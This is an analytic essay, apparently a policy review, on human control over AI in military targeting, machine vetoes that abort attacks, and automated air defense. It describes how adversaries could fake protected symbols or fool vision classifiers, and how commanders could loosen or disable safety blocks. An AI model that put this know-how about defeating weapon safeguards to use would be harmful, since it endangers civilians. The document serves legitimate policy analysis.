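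1. *Find.* Software can pick out the truck and the rifles from hours of video. It may not know that armed men stop there every morning, whereas an analyst who has watched the town for weeks may recognize the guards changing shift. The handover fails if a rifle with a score of 0.7 reaches the next person simply as "armed men". In Kunar, Afghanistan, in 2011, US soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw figures on a ridge, apparently digging, one with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four.
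2. *Fix.* Software can give the truck's position to within a few meters and match the building to a map. If the clinic opened last month, the map may still show a warehouse. A person can phone the local health office. Precise coordinates discourage this kind of checking, because they look as if someone has already done it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* recalls the American satellite-guided bomb that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and killed three journalists. The bomb flew to the coordinates it was given, but planners had put their intended target in the wrong place.
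3. *Track.* Software can follow the truck and work out that it came from the front. It may miss why the truck stopped, which a person might guess from the way two of the men are carrying a third. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours while they drove to a point some 12 kilometers from US troops. Imagery analysts told the crew that there were children present, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. Software could forward every analyst's note unchanged, but an automatic summary could also leave out the children.
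4. *Target.* Software that compares weapons and their risk to bystanders may not know how much these four men matter to the commander's plan, or that their group is negotiating a truce. The commander has to settle whether the men are lawful targets, how much risk to patients is acceptable, and whether to wait. The handover can fail if the screen offers three weapons but no option to wait. At this step, software may also notice things that staff overlook. In Raqqa, Syria, an airstrike on a bridge reportedly killed no civilians but cut the city's main water pipe, leaving an estimated 200,000 people without safe water. CNA suggests using AI to predict such effects.
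5. *Engage.* Terminal guidance can keep a missile on the truck better than a person could. But if the commander approved the strike because the clinic's yard was empty, the missile needs that condition too, or patients may walk into the yard after the approval without anything changing. A person can state the condition before launch and watch for it afterward. The helicopter pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw people in bright clothing, which suggested women. They were too late to prevent the disaster, but their check did end the attack.
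6. *Assess.* Software can confirm that the truck burned and the clinic lost part of its roof. To learn who the men were, somebody usually has to ask. In 2010, US snipers killed a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon, and Afghan police beside them then recognized him as a local farmer. If software logs such a case as "target destroyed" and nobody corrects the entry, the next version may train on it as a success.

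### Control before the trigger

People decided to shoot in all of the Afghan cases. CNA concludes from such misidentifications that requiring a person to make the final decision does not reliably protect civilians. It recommends human control across the whole targeting process.

The main evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the NATO-led force changed how it planned operations after 2009. Planners considered risks to civilians earlier, spent more time learning what normal life looked like in an area, and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. CNA attributes this to soldiers having to make fewer decisions under immediate pressure.

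The report also reexamines the 2003 case in which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. A radar plane had identified the jet as friendly, but the Patriot unit had not matched that identification to its own track. Planners had also not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. Matching the identification to the track or setting up corridors might have saved the pilot without anyone having to make a better decision in the final seconds.

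Drones in Afghanistan had civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. CNA blames complicated command arrangements, poor information sharing, and confidence in the drones' precision that led units to adopt inadequate procedures. The finding covers one period of one war, and drones may have had harder missions. Still, it is some evidence against Asaro's hope that remote operators will make better decisions because they are safe from enemy fire.

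The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* reaches a similar conclusion about the final decision. It argues that higher stakes don't make a human in the loop more necessary, because people correct fewer errors in a crisis, when they must act quickly on incomplete information.

CNA's cases support adding earlier controls more than they support removing the final human decision to shoot. Nearly all of them are failures, so they can't show how often a soldier looked again and held fire. Casualties fell in Afghanistan when the force there reformed its earlier planning, but people still decided whether to shoot throughout the reforms, so nobody knows what would have happened with the planning alone.

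### Human judgment before launch

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, applies the same idea to autonomous weapons. He argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. He complains that Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before launching such a weapon, and he proposes four "pillars" to fill the gap:

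- *Certification.* Operators and planners would have to qualify on autonomous weapons, with training that includes simulated missions.
- *Authority.* The required rank would depend on the weapon. A division might control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- *Restrictions.* Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
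- *Accountability.* Units would investigate every unintended engagement, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it has for aviation.

Deveraux thinks trained staff who plan a lawful attack in this way have exercised appropriate human judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon strikes.

His restrictions might protect the men at the clinic. He suggests that a policy could bar autonomous weapons from attacking people, or wheeled vehicles easily confused with civilian ones, which would rule out attacking a pickup. But he worries that allowing only unmistakable targets, such as air defenses and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons much less useful. He would rather forbid specific actions and leave the rest to commanders.

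He also sees no technological reason why a machine couldn't recognize a typical fighter by signs such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in an area the enemy controls. But an armed guard at a clinic in an enemy-controlled town would show two of those signs, the weapon and the location, and so would a fighter in ordinary clothes. Deveraux himself quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection that distinguishing combatants from noncombatants is not the same as distinguishing legitimate targets from illegitimate ones.

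Human judgment before launch works better when less can change before impact. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired artillery shells that each released two small munitions. As they fell, these munitions scanned a patch of ground about 150 meters across and attacked any vehicle they detected. They destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles. Because the munitions took so little time to fall, an officer who knew that patch well could be fairly sure what they would find.

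The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was meant to search a much larger area than an artillery shell, and for longer. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary quoted by Deveraux, says leaders feared unintended engagements, especially as the search area or mission time grew. If a commander checks a town at eight and a pickup truck arrives at half past nine, nobody has judged that truck, however good the planning was. Saying that a human is "always in the loop" doesn't distinguish an artillery shell from a weapon that searches for hours, because it is true even of a land mine, which someone designed and placed.

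### Who directs whom?

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09, calls his preferred arrangement a centaur. He took the term from chess, where teams of people and computers had played better than either could alone. In targeting, the human directs, and the machine supplies speed and precision. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), he called machine intelligence "brittle" because it often does well at narrow tasks but fails badly outside them, while human intelligence adapts.

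Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many human-machine teams the AI will direct and people will do the physical work. They call such a team a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head and a man's body. Their main argument is that AI has advanced faster than robotics, so choosing targets and planning routes are easier to automate than hauling shells through mud. In Amazon's warehouses, software already tells workers what to fetch and where to find it. On a battlefield, soldiers might similarly load and maintain guns while software decides what to fire at.

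They also argue that context sometimes makes the legal question easy. If every enemy tank in an area is a lawful target, a machine that reliably recognizes enemy tanks has most of what it needs to choose among them. At the clinic, the legal question remains even though the machine recognizes everything correctly.

Chess has since come to support Sparrow and Henschke's argument more strongly. In U.S. Army War College's *AI* (2023), a podcast with Scharre and Sparrow, Scharre says that people no longer add any value to the best chess programs and that "the human just gets in the way". He also mentions a role that the former world champion Garry Kasparov calls the shepherd, a person who chooses the right program for each job. But chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. Assigning weapons to incoming missiles is somewhat similar,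 but deciding whether four fighters are worth a risk to patients is different because people disagree about the best result.

A minotaur, in which the machine directs the humans, can look like human-machine teaming on paper. Scharre treats the US Army's gun system against rockets and mortar shells, whose operator must authorize each engagement, as a model centaur, in which the human directs the machine. Sparrow and Henschke suspect it is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine. An army could check this by recording how often staff reject a suggested target or choose one the software did not suggest. If they almost never do either, the software is in effect choosing the targets, though it may be choosing them well.

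Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that the answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. An AI that directs a squad may be under a human officer's command, and that officer may have real control over the mission even though the soldiers mostly follow the AI.

### Open sea and city streets

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little clutter, but opposes them in close ground combat.

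His argument begins with a mistake he made in August 2009, while leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Ramos thinks that AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he wants it only to inform the decision, because he believes that close combat requires judgment that data and computing power cannot supply. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier works out which from behavior and context, while a computer, he says, compares pixels with statistical patterns.

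The story is better evidence for using AI as an adviser than for his claim about what AI can never do. Ramos had excellent soldiers, air support and good communications, and he still got it wrong. The crouching child is a hard case for soldiers too, as the incident with the girls in Kunar showed. A description of how the machine works isn't evidence that it would make more errors in such cases than a soldier assisted by AI.

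His division by environment is more convincing. CNA also recommends starting with easier settings, including underwater warfare and air defense, and with targets such as missiles, tactical aircraft and armored vehicles. But "air" is too broad. In 2003 the sky over Iraq held few civilians and many friendly aircraft, and Patriot missiles shot down two of those aircraft. A setting is easy when hardly anything in it resembles the target, and this can change within a day.

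### When machines reason about context

Scharre (2017) asks which decisions people should still make in war if they had every technology they could imagine. One approach is to ask what each human contribution at the clinic depends on.

| What a person adds | What it rests on | Effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a rifle from a crutch | Perception | The advantage shrinks |
| Realizing that the men have brought in a casualty | Interpretation | It probably shrinks |
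| Knowing when the guards change shift | Local information | It shrinks if the AI gets the information |
| Deciding how much risk to patients is acceptable | Authority | None, unless people delegate the decision |

Basing a permanent division of labor on the idea that machines can't interpret a scene would be unwise. The machines Scharre called "brittle" in 2015 were mostly specialized systems. By 2023 he was describing GPT-4's human-level performance on a range of cognitive tests, and Sparrow admitted that a few years earlier he would have guessed that AI was 30 years from writing good philosophy essays. A model that reasons about context could list innocent explanations for four armed men beside a clinic and suggest what to look for next. It might do this more consistently than a tired officer who already expects an attack.

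Even such a model would not have the guards' schedule unless someone, such as a liaison officer, entered it. Once she has, her own review adds less because the machine has the same information. She remains useful as long as she keeps learning things the system doesn't contain, which is more likely if she spends her time talking to people in the town than approving targets. More context also gives an enemy more to fake. Fighters who know that the software gives weight to stretchers may start carrying ammunition on them.

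Better perception does not give a machine the authority to approve an attack. An autonomous weapon "is no more a legal agent than an M16 rifle is", Scharre says in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity*. Software might learn to predict very accurately how much risk to patients a commander would accept, but its prediction would still not be the commander's permission. Having authority doesn't make people better at recognizing guards, however, so a rule that people must decide is not evidence that they will make fewer wrongful engagements.

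A commander can also exercise authority in advance, for example by forbidding any strike within 200 meters of a clinic. Software could apply that rule at any hour if it has the clinics' locations. Such rules are harder to write for situations nobody has foreseen. The commander may not have anticipated that a nurse would start treating patients in a house yesterday, and a weapon that follows the clinic rule exactly could still attack a truck parked outside that house.

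## Could a machine have authority to stop an attack but not to start one?

If a commander forbids strikes within 200 meters of a clinic, software in the weapon could enforce the rule even when staff forget it under pressure. A person would still have to start every attack, and the software could only stop it. The choice between an autonomous weapon and an AI adviser leaves out this option. Fighter aircraft have a similar system, which takes over when the pilot is about to hit the ground.

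### A minimal proposal

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call their version "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. It works like this:

1. People choose a target and order the attack, taking into account any protected sites they know about.
2. The weapon's own sensors examine the area that the attack will affect.
3. If the software detects a protected object or behavior that the staff did not expect, the weapon disobeys the order and follows a failsafe instruction instead.
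4. The weapon records what happened, for later review.

The software has to recognize protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations such as hospitals, and signs of surrender, including radio beacons. It should also recognize people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded, but this is much harder.

This is still a narrower task than judging who may be attacked. At the clinic with the four armed men, MinAI would only have to find the red cross on the roof. It would not have to work out whether the men were guards or fighters, or how much their deaths would help the commander. If it found no cross, the commander would still have to judge whether the attack was lawful.

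MinAI reacts only to what the staff did not expect, so it won't stop a commander who knows about the clinic and attacks anyway. It guards against mistakes, which are common. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which armed forces committed to the law harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority. Staff missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters.

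But most of the people in such incidents probably weren't displaying a protected symbol. The girls cutting grass in Kunar weren't, and neither is the driver of a crane truck. Galliott and Scholz's examples of incidents that AI in weapons might prevent include a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it. The train has no protected symbol either, so the weapon would have to recognize civilians in general to stop that attack. The law allows some attacks that endanger civilians, so a weapon that called off every attack when it detected a civilian would be stricter than the law. A weapon that called off an attack only when the harm to civilians would be excessive would have to judge proportionality, which MinAI is meant to avoid. As a compromise, the staff could enter how many bystanders they expect, and the weapon could call off the attack if it counted more.

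### How Arkin's governor differs

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" also blocks attacks, but it is part of a weapon that chooses its own actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that first checks a proposed attack against a set of prohibitions. If the attack violates none, the governor searches for the weapon, targeting pattern and release position most likely to destroy the target with the least collateral damage. According to *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, Arkin's design holds fire unless the attack satisfies every relevant rule. A human operator can override it, but the machine warns that the attack may be a war crime.

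Galliott and Scholz call this approach "maximally-just" and think its more complicated reasoning creates more opportunities for fatal errors. The two designs also behave differently when their sensors are blocked. If smoke covers the target, Arkin's weapon holds fire because it cannot confirm that an attack is permitted, while a MinAI weapon carries out the order because it detects nothing protected.

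*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Arkin's governor depends on the robot first classifying people and situations correctly. MinAI has the same weakness, but its errors have more limited effects. If it misses a red cross, the army is no worse off than with an ordinary weapon, provided nobody was relying on the software.

### What a block gains and costs

Suppose people approve 100 attacks, of which 5 are wrongful. If the machine blocks 60 percent of the wrongful attacks, it stops 3 and leaves 2. A veto can't add a wrongful engagement at the target, as long as people approve the same attacks as before.

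It can also remove lawful ones. If the machine wrongly blocks 2 percent of the other 95 attacks, the army loses 1.9 lawful targets. The table compares this with two less favorable cases. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Wrongful attacks approved | Wrongful attacks blocked | Wrongful attacks remaining | Lawful attacks blocked | Lawful attacks lost per wrongful one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
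| Machine has its own evidence | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Machine shares the source of three errors | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| More careful staff | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

In the second row, three of the five mistakes come from an outdated record that the machine also uses. The machine can't catch those three, but it catches 60 percent of the other two. In the third row, the staff make a tenth as many mistakes, so the machine has few to catch but still blocks about as many lawful attacks. As with human vetoes over machines, the number of lawful attacks blocked per prevented mistake rises as the party being checked gets better.

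Whether a machine can stop a mistaken attack depends heavily on the evidence it has. In 2015, US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for a military target even though it was on the no-strike list. Devitt and colleagues point out that this was a short-notice strike in defense of troops on the ground, and that the usual planning, including checks of the list, may work poorly in such cases. A weapon that carried the hospital's coordinates could have aborted the attack.

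At Minab, by contrast, a block that took its list of protected sites from the same outdated database would not have stopped the missiles. An onboard camera would have had to recognize the school, and schools have no standard symbol.

Even the red cross can be hard to detect. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* treats it as an easy case because people often paint the symbol large and in high contrast on roofs. But Devitt and colleagues note that a colored marking may not stand out to the infrared sensors that many armed forces use, and that dust and darkness can hide it.

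The harm from a false block depends on what the target does after escaping. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result. Nobody knows, but a machine that wrongly blocked a strike could cause the same kind of harm. If troops had called for the strike because they were under fire, they could be killed.

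### Why not just warn the person?

A warning would avoid some of these problems, because a person could ignore a false one. But people may ignore correct warnings too. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) had Australian officer cadets play a gunner protecting colleagues. The cadets watched short clips of a person approaching and decided whether to shoot. Some clips labelled the object in the person's hands, sometimes wrongly. In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear footage, and in the second, 27 others saw blurred footage.

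The labels, even when correct, had no significant effect in either round. In one set of clear clips with wrong labels, the researchers' model gave a 94 percent chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 percent when the person held an oddly shaped camera.

If the software had been able to block the shot, a correct label would have saved the person with the camera. But a wrong label might have stopped the cadets from shooting someone who was about to fire on their colleagues. The rounds of the experiment were small, so the researchers may have missed an effect of the labels. Recognizing a camera also goes beyond MinAI's short list. Still, the experiment suggests that giving the same software a veto could change far more decisions, for better and for worse, than using it only to advise.

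### Faked signs

An enemy who knows that weapons will not attack anything marked with a red cross has a reason to paint one on a missile launcher. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is perfidy, which the law of war already forbids. They also suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Since MinAI reacts only to unexpected signs, staff who have identified a fake can enter it as expected, and the weapon will then attack. This works only after someone has discovered the trick, and staff could mark a real hospital as a fake by mistake.

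Devitt and colleagues add that software could recognize the outline of a tank as well as the cross on its side, and compare both with satellite images or with the beacons of real aid vehicles. That should help with tanks, but would help much less with an ordinary truck, which could really belong to an aid organization.

Markings can also fool software without looking suspicious to people. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers altered stop signs in ways that resembled ordinary wear, and a neural network classified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team found that the trick failed against software that must first locate the sign in a scene, as a weapon would have to do with a target. Galliott and Scholz consider a universal trick unlikely under real conditions but call for more research. They also want MinAI's code and training images made public so that researchers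 can find and fix weaknesses, although this would let an enemy practice against the software.

Hiding a real red cross from the machine keeps it from blocking the attack, so the human decision stands as it would have without the block. Faking a red cross makes the machine block attacks on lawful targets. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses weapons with built-in limits on offensive use, similarly warns that adversaries might trick such weapons into staying locked when their owner needs them. If fakes became common, armies would probably make the software less sensitive, and real hospitals would lose some of their protection.

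### Who can switch it off?

A commander who has lost several launchers to false blocks will want to disable the system. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) proposes AI that can overrule a gun's user. To address a similar worry about hackers, it suggests that manufacturers build the block into hardware that nobody can alter. Nuclear weapons offer some precedent. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites their electronic locks as evidence that armed forces can credibly lock a weapon.

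But nuclear locks keep out people who lack authority to use the weapon. With a machine that can only stop attacks, the person who wants the block removed may be the one in charge. An army that owns the weapons can order a version without the block, or set it so loosely that it rarely stops an attack. Commanders already have considerable discretion over Palantir's software for checking whether a planned strike is near civilian buildings. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the software always searches the global no-strike list, but commanders choose the other data, the search radius and the number of checks. They can also disregard the result, because the software only informs them.

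An army has good reasons to allow some overrides, such as when the machine wrongly blocks an attack while troops are under fire. It could require a second officer to approve each override, and it could keep a record that investigators outside the unit can read. These rules wouldn't restrain a government that wants the attacks to go ahead, but they would make it harder for hurried staff to switch off the protection unnoticed.

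### Will people check less carefully?

Operators may relax if they expect the machine to catch their mistakes. If it blocks 60 percent of wrongful approvals, these would have to rise from 5 to 12.5 in 100 before the block did more harm than good, because 40 percent of 12.5 is 5. If it catches only 1.2 of every 5 mistakes, as in the second row of the table, a rise to about 6.6 would cancel the benefit. So a narrow block that people believe is broad could easily leave civilians worse off.

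In *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, Galliott and Scholz (2020) list complacency and the transfer of responsibility among MinAI's potential consequences. Their proposed code calls for recording such transfers and for military education and training. Recording who was responsible won't by itself make anyone examine a potential target, such as a truck, more carefully.

The record of blocked attacks may be more useful. Each entry is an attack that a person approved and the machine classified as wrong. If investigators find out what was at the target, the staff learn about mistakes that would otherwise have killed someone or gone unnoticed. The army can also see whether wrongful approvals increase once the machine can block attacks, at least among the mistakes the machine can detect.

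### What armies have tested

The components for a machine that could stop an attack exist. Devitt and colleagues show software marking red crosses on tents and trucks, and describe Australian trials in which it identified a white flag and people with their hands up. They give examples but no error rates. Riotact (2023) also describes a military vision system that recognizes protected symbols and raised hands.

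Athena AI, an Australian company whose software does similar work, comes closest to offering a machine veto. Its co-founder Stephen Bornstein says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* that the software lets a weapon be waved off if a civilian enters the strike radius, while a human still has to authorize the attack. He also says Australian defense scientists tested it with soldiers who direct air strikes, in an exercise where civilians and protected people changed roles, and that the soldiers made faster and more lawful decisions. This is the company's own account, and the test involved people using the software to make decisions, so it doesn't show how often a weapon would correctly refuse their orders.

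Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, who teach at West Point, describe a more ambitious version in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate*. Weapons in a swarm could share images and suspend an attack if they detected civilians or the target didn't match its description. They present this as something autonomy could make possible, not as a system in service.

The Storm Shadow cruise missile, which is in service, uses an older kind of check. Near the target, it compares an infrared image with a stored picture, according to the *2019 storm shadow datasheet* (2019). This can show that the missile has found the wrong building, but not that the right building is now full of civilians, unless their presence changes how it looks from outside.

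### Where does the weapon go?

A weapon that aborts its attack still has to come down somewhere. A drone that can circle or fly home has time to find a safe place. A cruise missile traveling at 250 meters per second that detects a bus two seconds before impact has only 500 meters left, and it may avoid the bus but hit a house behind it.

Before launch, planners can choose a place for a missile to crash if it aborts its attack. Storm Shadow reportedly has this option for when it can't identify its target. But somebody has to check the crash site for civilians too, and the missile must still be able to reach it. An army could set a point on the flight path after which the missile no longer aborts, but this would rule out aborting in the final seconds, when its camera has the best view.

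Aborts after false alarms carry the same risk. In the first row of the table, the machine aborts 4.9 attacks and prevents 3 wrongful engagements. If one abort in ten killed civilians somewhere else, the aborts would cause about 0.5 new incidents, and the gain would still be large. With the more careful staff in the last row, the machine would abort about 2.3 attacks and prevent 0.3 wrongful engagements. At the same rate, those aborts would cause about 0.2 new incidents, which would cancel most of the benefit, and the army would also lose two lawful targets.

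## When is an attack too fast for a human to decide?

Software in a cruise missile can call off an attack two seconds before impact, when no person could react in time. People defending against such a missile are also short of time. How short depends on how far away they detect it, how fast it flies, how many other missiles come with it, and how long a person needs to check each one.

### The time arithmetic

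A drone flying toward a base at 50 meters per second arrives 40 seconds after the base detects it 2 kilometers away. An operator who needs 5 seconds to check each target and approve a shot can handle 8 drones in that time. If 30 arrive together, the other 22 reach the base before she gets to them.

If a clearer picture from better perception cuts each review to 1 second, she can complete 40 reviews. That is enough for all 30, but would not be enough for 60.

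In general, the number of targets one operator can clear is *d*/(*v* × *t*), where *d* is the detection distance, *v* the attackers' speed and *t* the time per review. The table applies this to some invented cases:

| Attackers | Time until arrival | Cleared at 5 seconds each | Cleared at 1 second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, detected at 2 km | 40 seconds | 8 | 40 |
| 50 m/s, detected at 10 km | 200 seconds | 40 | 200 |
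| 150 m/s, detected at 2 km | 13 seconds | 2 | 13 |

Earlier detection therefore helps as much as faster review, without hurrying anyone. More operators would help too. Four could clear 32 drones at 5 seconds per drone, provided that no two checked the same one.

The example leaves out the time an interceptor needs to reach the drone. Suppose the base must hit each drone at least 500 meters away, with interceptors that fly at 100 meters per second. The drones reach that point after 30 seconds, and an interceptor takes 5 seconds to get there, so the operator must give the last approval by 25 seconds. That is enough time to approve strikes on only 5 drones at the slower pace and 25 at the faster one, so the operator can no longer handle even the group of 30.

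One second may also be too short for a meaningful review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and says that people need roughly 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. An operator who has been watching the same radar tracks for several minutes may need less time than a driver who has just looked up. But if she needed 3 seconds per drone, she would clear only 13 of the 30.

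ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exception for time-critical defenses. The exception would cover most of the attacks in which 5 seconds makes a difference. For a planned strike, 5 seconds is a very weak requirement. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names took about four times the proposed minimum.

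### How ships and cities defend themselves

US Navy crews in the Red Sea have made decisions at close to this speed. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told CBS that a missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, hits its target about 75 seconds after launch. The Palestine Chronicle quotes him as saying this leaves a destroyer's captain "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down. CBS News reported that four American warships in the area had shot down more than a dozen Houthi ballistic missiles. So a person can approve each shot when missiles come one or two at a time, and 15 seconds is enough for three if each decision takes 5 seconds.

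If a missile gets past these defenses, the ship's last protection is often the Phalanx gun. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) says the Navy built it for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, in automatic mode the gun ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 meters and opens fire at 3,600. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 5,500 meters between in about 18 seconds. In that time, an operator who needed 5 seconds for each missile could approve three of the six. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* says that a Phalanx in the Red Sea destroyed a Houthi missile less than a mile from the ship, which is about five seconds away at that speed.

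People still make decisions about such a weapon, but mostly before the attack. Someone decides when to switch on the automatic mode. A commander can approve a class of target in advance, such as anything that flies toward the ship above a certain speed, or a sector, such as an arc to the north where no friendly aircraft will fly for the next hour. An operator then watches and can stop the gun, which fires 75 rounds a second in its later versions. If the operator takes two seconds to react, the gun has already fired 150 rounds, so stopping it is more likely to spare the next target than the first.

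Leaving the automatic mode off can also be fatal. In 1987 two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a working Phalanx, but the crew had not activated it. Military Machine says the Navy then required ships in combat zones to keep the gun in automatic mode.

The US Army's land version of the gun still needs an operator to authorize each engagement, so a short flight time doesn't always rule out human approval, at least when only a few rockets or shells arrive together.

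Ukraine rarely faces only a few. Russia launched 63,000 attack drones at it in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Sky Sentinel is a turret with a heavy machine gun, which Ukraine was still testing in combat in May 2025. It works like this:

1. A radar reports something in the air, and the turret's camera finds it.
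2. Software distinguishes a drone from a bird.
3. The software tracks the drone, works out its speed and path, allows for wind and calculates how far ahead of it to aim.
4. The turret aims the gun while an operator "simply monitors the system".

By October 2026, twelve of these turrets were guarding Kyiv and had shot down some of Russia's new jet-powered drones. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) quotes an air force spokesman as saying that they "eliminate the human factor". Neither account makes clear whether an operator has to approve the first shot. The gun's range is only a little over a kilometer, which a drone flying at 100 meters per second crosses in about 10 seconds, so an operator would have time for two approvals at most.

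These turrets have not solved the problem. Katola (2026) reports in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* that a third of the jet-powered drones evaded interception in October. The US military has tested another AI-powered turret, Edda, against swarms of drones (Shephard, *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms*).

The German company Helsing's Contra system is supposed to handle hundreds or thousands of drones and missiles at once and decide by itself which to intercept, "while maintaining human oversight", writes Safronov (2026) in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*. With a thousand targets, that oversight can hardly mean that a person checks each one. Helsing has signed a contract to supply the system but is still testing the interceptors.

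One of those interceptors, however, could give people more time. It takes off as soon as the system detects a target, receives guidance from the ground on the way, and can wait in the air, so a person could decide while it is flying. In the example with 30 drones, an operator whose interceptors were waiting 500 meters out could keep approving targets until the drones reached them, 30 seconds after detection. At 1 second per target, the operator would again have just enough time to approve all 30.

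### When automatic fire is less dangerous to civilians

Mistakes by these defenses usually do less harm than mistakes in a strike on the ground. If a turret fires at a bird or a hobbyist's drone, there is nobody aboard to kill. The weapon also covers a small area, and its owner can know what normally flies there. Holding fire is riskier than it would be in a strike on a truck, because the people in danger are the ones the gun protects. The operator who approves shots at only 8 of 30 drones may judge each one correctly and still let the other 22 hit the base.

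The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 follows similar reasoning in exempting supervised defenses like the Phalanx from senior review. The exemption applies when they stop "time-critical or saturation attacks" by firing only at materiel (equipment). But it also covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where a delay would not endanger a crew.

The word "materiel" doesn't settle much either. An earlier version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive allowed such defenses "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". An aircraft carrying 200 people would seem to satisfy both wordings.

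Civilian aircraft are the main reason why automatic air defense can be a bad idea. Suppose that on a typical night automatic fire stops 20 more drones than an operator could, and that one in five of those would have killed someone. It saves four lives a night. If it once shoots down an airliner with 160 people aboard, it cancels the benefit of 40 such nights. (These numbers are invented.)

Automatic guns pose less risk to civilian aircraft in Kyiv because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. A machine gun with a range of one kilometer also can't reach an airliner at cruising height, although it could hit a low-flying medical helicopter, and its stray bullets land in the city. Long-range interceptors near a working airport would be far more dangerous.

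Civilian aircraft often fly over American bases at home. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told officials in November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers buying, fielding and using the weapons, but not approval of each shot. Still, an army that records the risks of caution should also record how often its defenses track or aim at the wrong aircraft, because otherwise its records will always favor going faster.

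Human approval doesn't reliably protect airliners, since the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot one down in the Persian Gulf a year after the attack on the *Stark*. Deferral might work better. The system would fire by itself at tracks that fly like attack drones and leave anything that might have people aboard to an operator. If 2 of 32 tracks are doubtful, she has up to 20 seconds for each, but she would never get to review an aircraft that the software confidently mistook for a drone.

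### Imposed and chosen speed

People targeted by an incoming missile have only until it arrives to respond, but US commanders chose their own pace when their forces attacked about 1,000 targets in Iran in a day.

A simple test of whether a human has time to decide is what would happen if the decision took another minute. An incoming missile would hit the ship, while a headquarters building would still be there. A mobile launcher falls in between because it may drive off or fire, but an analyst who has ten minutes before it reaches cover can use most of that time to decide.

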